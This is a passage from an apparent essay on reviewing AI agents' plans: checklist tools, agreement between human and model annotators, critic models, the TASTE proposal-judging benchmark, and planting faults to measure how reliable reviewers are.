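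*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes a system called AgentRx that resembles a checklist. A language model lists the conditions that a correct run should meet, the system checks every step against them, and another model uses the results to make the final judgement. Because the first model writes the conditions for the specific task, they can be more specific than a general list of error modes. But the final judgement can suffer if that model leaves out a condition that matters, much as a TAFEI analyst misses errors after leaving out a state of the device.

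### How far reviewers agree

All of these scores depend on human labels, and people often disagree about where a failure occurred. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous, because finding the decisive step can require a lot of expertise.

Chang and colleagues' annotators reached an alpha of 0.59 on whether a procedure contained a critical failure, but only 0.31 on where the first one was, even though no procedure had more than 15 steps. In early trials, many annotators either treated every difference from the reference as critical or overlooked obvious failures in fluent text. They differed partly in threshold, as cautious and lenient SHERPA analysts do, and partly in whether they noticed the failures at all.

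Simple percentages can again hide disagreement. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled agents' runs using 17 error codes. They agreed on 86.8% of decisions, but kappa was only 0.47 because most codes did not apply to most runs. If both people used the codes about equally often, their any-two agreement was about 38%, almost the same as the estimate for the students who used TAFEI. A language model agreed with one person on 91.5% of decisions and with the other on 84.5%, so its apparent accuracy depended on whose labels counted as correct.

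Two models can disagree just as much. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the main failures in the same agent runs. Across six sets of tasks, their scores for matching failure locations correspond to an any-two agreement of roughly 34% to 58%, and kappa for the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64. *BenchTrace* calls agreement "generally high", but a kappa of 0.23 is only fair on the usual scale. Human experts had to settle the conflicts.

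Reviewers agree more when they name a given failure or follow a precise rule. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a person and a language model named failures with a kappa of 0.72 for cases from research papers and 0.81 for cases from GitHub. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), an independent annotator and a rule-based program decided when someone should intervene in an agent's run, with a kappa of 0.90. Precise rules seem to make reviewers more consistent, but the rules may still be wrong or incomplete.

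That annotator also made an error that SHERPA would have predicted. In a second set of 60 runs, the annotator pressed "n" instead of "y" three times. Those slips alone lowered kappa from 0.92 to 0.79. An organisation that relies on a reviewer's ticks should therefore make them easy to correct.

### Help from a model critic

A model can also act as a critic, pointing out possible faults to a human reviewer. Some of the clearest evidence that this works comes from computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by other models. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

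In that study, people improved the result mainly by removing false alarms. The 40-step example shows what this could mean for a plan. Suppose a critic with the same illustrative rates flags 1.1 bad steps and 7.6 good ones. A person reviews only the flagged steps and dismisses three-quarters of the false alarms, along with 10% of the correct flags. The list shrinks from nearly nine steps to about three, and the share of flags on bad steps rises from 13% to 34%. But the chance that a bad step gets through rises from 70% to 75%, because the person dismisses some correct flags. The person also never looks at the bad steps the critic missed.

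To catch errors the critic missed, the person has to read the whole plan, preferably before seeing the critic's flags. This takes longer but preserves the independence that makes a second reviewer worthwhile. Code reviewers also have an advantage over plan reviewers, because they can often run the program to check whether a reported bug is real.

### Judging research proposals

When a plan has no single faulty step, the reviewer has to decide whether it is worth carrying out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model. In each of 92 pairs, the model being tested has to choose the proposal that one researcher strongly preferred, so guessing would score 50%.

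The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%. All the other models, including later ones such as Claude Opus 5, scored within the range that guessing could produce. Newer models are therefore not necessarily better at this judgement, although small differences mean little with only 92 pairs.

Predicting which of two sound proposals researchers prefer is a different task from finding a bad step in a plan. A model could be poor at the first and still notice that a plan pays the wrong account. Other experts' opinions also set the standard, because nobody ran the proposed studies to see which was more useful. Anthropic, the company behind the work, explains that the test focuses on cases where people agree.

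Without that selection, a researcher's preference before any discussion matched those of others only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that the researcher was very confident about after discussing the proposals with a colleague. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing of earlier work, both of which a conversation can resolve. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. A checklist is unlikely to settle those differences.

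A written rubric seemed to help the models a little. In the published comparison of five models, every score was higher with the rubric, and the average rose from 47% to 55%. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

### The case for and against a checklist

A team can write a checklist of a dozen questions in a day, and a language model can apply it to every plan within minutes. The completed checklist also records what the reviewer considered, whereas a reviewer who simply reads and approves the plan leaves no such record. If a plan fails, the team can find out whether the reviewer considered the fault and dismissed it, or whether no question covered it. Better training might solve the first problem, while the second requires a new question.

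Checklists may also catch more faults than unaided reading, as structured methods did in the vending machine study. The fault in the currency plan is a good candidate, because the question "Does any step contain two actions?" describes it exactly. Clearer instructions may also make reviewers more consistent. Alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.59 after Chang and colleagues improved their training materials and added examples of borderline cases. But they also chose the three annotators who did best on a qualification test, so better instructions may explain only part of the gain.

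The main argument against checklists is that a completed one can inspire more confidence than it deserves, because a form with 40 ticks looks the same whether the reviewer thought hard about each step or barely read it. Suppose one plan in five is flawed. If GPT-5 approved a plan with the accuracy it had when it could consult a reference, the chance of a flaw would fall from 20% to about 5%. If the users in the GPT-3.5 experiment approved it, the chance would still be 20%.

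Reviewing does not always make people overconfident. In He et al., users who took part in planning and execution became less confident in their decisions and found the work more demanding. The risk of overconfidence may be greater for a manager who sees the finished form than for the reviewer who struggled to fill it in.

A checklist can thus improve a review and still give false reassurance. It is worth having if the team keeps its other safeguards, such as a trial run or a limit on what the agent may spend. A team that drops a trial run because every item is ticked may well end up worse off than it would be without the checklist.

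### What a reviewer's record should show

An organisation has to test its reviewers, whether people, models or both, to know how far it can trust their approvals. It can plant known faults in some plans, leave others sound, and mix both kinds into the reviewers' ordinary work. The invented record below is for a reviewer who checks plans of about 40 steps.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 55 of 100 |
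| – Wrong values | 30 of 40 |
| – Contradictions between steps | 17 of 30 |
| – Missing steps | 8 of 30 |
| Good steps flagged | 20% |
| Flags per sound plan | 8 |
| Overlap between two reviews of the same plan | 45% (14% expected by chance) |

Estimating a reviewer's hit rate precisely takes a fairly large number of planted faults. A reviewer who finds 11 of 20 could have a true hit rate from about 34% to 74%. For one who finds 55 of 100, the range narrows to 45% to 64%. Even a reviewer who finds all 20 of 20 might have a true hit rate as low as 86%. At that rate, the reviewer would miss at least one of two bad steps about a quarter of the time.

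Results for each kind of fault are more useful than the total. This reviewer finds three-quarters of the wrong values but barely a quarter of the missing steps, so the team should add questions about missing steps or have another reviewer check for them.

False alarms have to be measured on sound plans as well as faulty ones. If every test plan contains a fault, reviewers will learn to keep looking until they find one. The team can also use the number of flags per plan to see how much work the reviewer creates, which a percentage can hide.

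To measure repeat agreement, the reviewer checks some plans twice, far enough apart that a person will have forgotten the first review. The team can then compare the two sets of flags using any-two agreement. If a reviewer had the illustrative rates but otherwise flagged steps at random, the two sets would overlap by about 14% on a plan with two bad steps. For a model, the team should also change the order of the questions between reviews, because order affected the models in *TASTE*.

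Invented faults may be too easy to find. Faults from plans that really failed are more realistic, provided several people agree on what went wrong. The team should keep the test plans out of any model's training data, repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change, and make sure no agent carries out a plan with a planted fault.

If two reviewers check the same test plans, the record should also include the faults that both missed. Reviewers who each miss 45 of 100 faults would both miss about 20 if their misses were independent, but about 33 with the shared blind spots assumed in the 40-step example. In the second case, the team would gain more from replacing one of them with a different kind of reviewer than from adding a third with the same background.
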